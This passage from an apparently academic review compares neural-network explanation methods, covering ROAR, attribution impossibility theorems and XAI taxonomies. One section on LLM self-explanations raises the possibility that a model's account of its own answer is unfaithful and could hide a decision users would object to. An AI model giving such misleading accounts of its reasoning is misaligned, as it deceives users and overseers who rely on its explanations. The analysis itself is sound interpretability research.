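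The last column complicates the result further, because SmoothGrad did best at choosing which pixels to keep. The sign of the gradients probably explains part of this. Pixels with strongly positive and strongly negative gradients may both lie on the object, and SmoothGrad ranks the positive ones highest and the negative ones lowest. Removing the top 90% then leaves the negative ones, which still show the object. But squaring a single gradient map, which removes the sign, made it only slightly better than random when no noise was added, so sign is not the whole explanation. Hooker and colleagues prefer the removal test because it separates the methods more widely, but a user who wants to know which pixels are enough for a prediction might reasonably prefer the test that keeps pixels.

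ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished heat maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They found that blurriness was consistently associated with good scores on three sets of pictures.

This bias may explain some of the similarities between methods from different categories. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Grad-CAM did well, and so did extremal perturbations, an interventionist method that searches for the most important area of a given size. Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did badly, with networks keeping their accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed. Each pair contains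 one method that alters the input and one that doesn't. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps made it perform about as well.

*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did well on CIFAR-10 and Integrated Gradients did badly. The other leading methods were the paper's own, which remove parts of the network before explaining an input. These are arguably explicit, so the leading methods included both explicit and non-explicit ones.

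### An impossibility theorem

Users often want to know what would happen to the output if one feature changed a little. For example, would a higher credit score make a loan more likely? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods with two properties cannot answer such questions reliably:

- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the baseline.
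- **Linearity:** If the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the network to belong to a class flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

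Under these conditions, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input. With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. The table shows three functions with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
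| min(x, 3 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| abs(x − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

A user cannot tell from an attribution of 1 whether raising x would raise or lower the output. An attribution of 0 does not mean that x is unimportant, because abs(x − 1) equals max(0, x − 1) for every x above 1. The plain gradient gives the right answer in all three cases, but only for small changes.

In general, no rule for interpreting these attributions can beat random guessing on every possible network. If a rule detects an effect at least 80% of the time in every network that has it, the rule also gives a false alarm at least 80% of the time in some network that lacks the effect.

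This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several datasets. They varied one feature at a time and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. On simple tables of data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, all five methods were close to guessing, but this test treated each pixel as a separate feature, and judging single pixels is much harder than finding an important region.

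The theorem is somewhat related to the interventionist distinction, because it depends on a baseline away from the input, and a method usually has to alter the input to use one. But LIME and SmoothGrad also alter the input, and they did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients on the tables. Whether a method is complete and linear therefore predicted performance better than whether it is interventionist. The explicit distinction did not help either, because LIME and Kernel SHAP are both explicit, while SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are both non-explicit.

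Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the network many times to answer it. For example, to find out whether an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark, a user can change the watermark and see whether the output changes. This test is interventionist, but it measures the effect directly instead of inferring it from an attribution.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, for strongly correlated features. If a table gives people's height in both centimetres and inches, one trained model may rely on the centimetres and an equally accurate one on the inches. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so a stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied. The computer-checked proof holds for any type of model, and the limit applies to any method that ranks features,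 whatever its category.

### Comparing explicit and non-explicit methods

The tests above include few explicit methods. ROAR requires a ranking of pixels, so it cannot score TCAV, which gives one number for each pair of concept and class, or circuit tracing, which describes steps inside a model.

In the direct comparisons in earlier sections, such as Grad-CAM with CAM and RISE with LIME, neither category consistently does better. The result depends on the methods and the measure.

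### A language model's account of its own answer

A language model can explain its answer in words. This requires no surrogate and no change to the model or its input, so the explanation seems to be non-explicit and non-interventionist, like a Grad-CAM heat map. But Grad-CAM applies a fixed formula to the network's activations and gradients, while a language model generates its explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The two distinctions therefore group a calculation from a network's internal values with a written statement that may be false.

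In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations from 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models, which only continue text, and half were versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The tasks included choosing which of two sentences violates common sense.

For each question, a program inserted a random adjective or adverb, and the researchers kept only the 5% of altered sentences that another model rated most natural. They recorded whether the inserted word changed the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changed the answer than when it did not.

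An older test looks only at the words that changed the answer and measures how often explanations mention them. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Siegel and colleagues instead use the correlation between changing the answer and appearing in the explanation:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

where a and b count the words that changed the answer, with and without a mention, and c and d do the same for words that didn't change it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 words change the answer, and the explanations mention 60 of those and 180 of the other 900. Then a = 60, b = 40, c = 180 and d = 720. The older test gives 0.6, but φ is only about 0.28, because the explanations also mention many words that had no effect.

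Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations by this measure. Training models to follow instructions had no consistent effect. It seemed to help on multiple-choice questions but not on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Siegel and colleagues attribute much of this to length, since longer explanations mention more of both the words that mattered and the words that didn't.

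The pretrained models in this comparison needed examples with explanations written by people, which arguably count as additional information and make the method explicit. The instruction-trained models could also explain their answers without such examples. Neither approach produced clearly more faithful explanations, so the distinction between explicit and non-explicit methods predicted little here.

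The improvement with size is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Siegel and colleagues point out that people and models may find the same words important in these tasks. A model that imitates a plausible human explanation would then score well without describing its own computation. The test also misses synonyms, as well as words that would have mattered if the question had not contained another sufficient reason. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks gave them no reason to hide anything. The results therefore provide little evidence about how truthfully a current model would explain a decision its users would object to.

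### Other ways to sort methods

Two other distinctions appear in most taxonomies. One separates local methods, which explain a single output, from global methods, which explain the network as a whole. The other separates post hoc methods from models with built-in explanations. Zhang and colleagues (2020) call the post hoc methods passive and the built-in ones active. Neither distinction separates Guided Backpropagation from Grad-CAM, because both are local and post hoc.

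In *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) sort methods by causal level instead. They applied their "xAI Ladder" to 81 papers on biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition, and argue that explanations can be complete only within a causal framework. Their scale gives more weight to what an explanation can establish than to what the method needs. However, placing a method on such a scale requires judging whether it reveals causes, which is often disputed.

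Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found at least one of three faults in each:

- **Redundancy:** One distinction largely settles another. In a 2020 taxonomy by Das and colleagues, for example, every gradient-based method is also post hoc.
- **Incompleteness:** Some methods fit none of the categories. A taxonomy with only gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based methods has no place for methods that read a model's attention weights.
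- **Inconsistency:** The categories mix unrelated criteria. Zhang and colleagues list "hidden semantics", which is a part of the model, alongside "rules", which are a form of explanation.

The taxonomies are also inconsistent with one another. Four of the six methods that appeared in more than one taxonomy received different labels. Søgaard also criticises the distinction between post hoc and built-in explanations, because a researcher can train an explanatory component together with the network for only part of the training, so any cut-off would be arbitrary.

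Søgaard proposes sorting methods by whether they are local or global and whether they rely on forward or backward passes through the network. This scheme does not predict quality either, since SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared differ in quality even though both are local and rely on backward passes. The scheme also seems to treat LIME inconsistently. Søgaard defines a global method as one that fits parameters to a sample, which would seem to include LIME, yet he lists LIME as local. He could reply that LIME needs only copies of one input rather than a representative sample, but that is a different criterion.

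Speith (2022) is more tolerant of such disagreements in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. Of the eleven papers reviewed, some sort methods by how they work, some by what they produce, some by several separate dimensions, and some by a mixture. Each approach suits different readers, since someone developing a new method needs to know how existing ones work, while someone choosing a method for an application needs to know what it produces. Speith thinks no single taxonomy is likely to be enough, and suggests a database of methods or a decision tree as alternatives.

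### Applying these criteria to the two distinctions

The two distinctions are not redundant, because a method's category under one does not determine its category under the other. They also cover every method, but only because each has a negative category for everything that doesn't fit the positive one. As a result, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and a language model's account of its own answer can share a category despite having little else in common.

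The main weakness of the categories is inconsistency. The 2024 definition of "explicit" combines changes to the architecture, which are a way of working in Speith's terms, with surrogate models, which are a result, and the need for extra information. The same method can also change category, CAM depending on the network and CEM depending on whether it uses its autoencoder. Classifying each version of a method separately would solve this problem, but the label would then apply to a particular use of CAM or CEM rather than to the method in general.

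AlRegib and Prabhushankar call such categories "ineffective in predicting the trends in explainability over time," a remark about the history of the field. They do not claim that the categories predict a method's quality, and the tests suggest that the categories are ineffective in predicting that too.

They see a clearer trend in the questions that methods answer. Older "direct" methods mark whatever supports the prediction, while newer "targeted" ones answer a specific question, such as why the network chose one class over another. This scheme separates Guided Backpropagation, which they call direct, from Grad-CAM, which they call targeted. But it also separates CAM from Grad-CAM, even though the two produce equivalent maps before ReLU on some networks.
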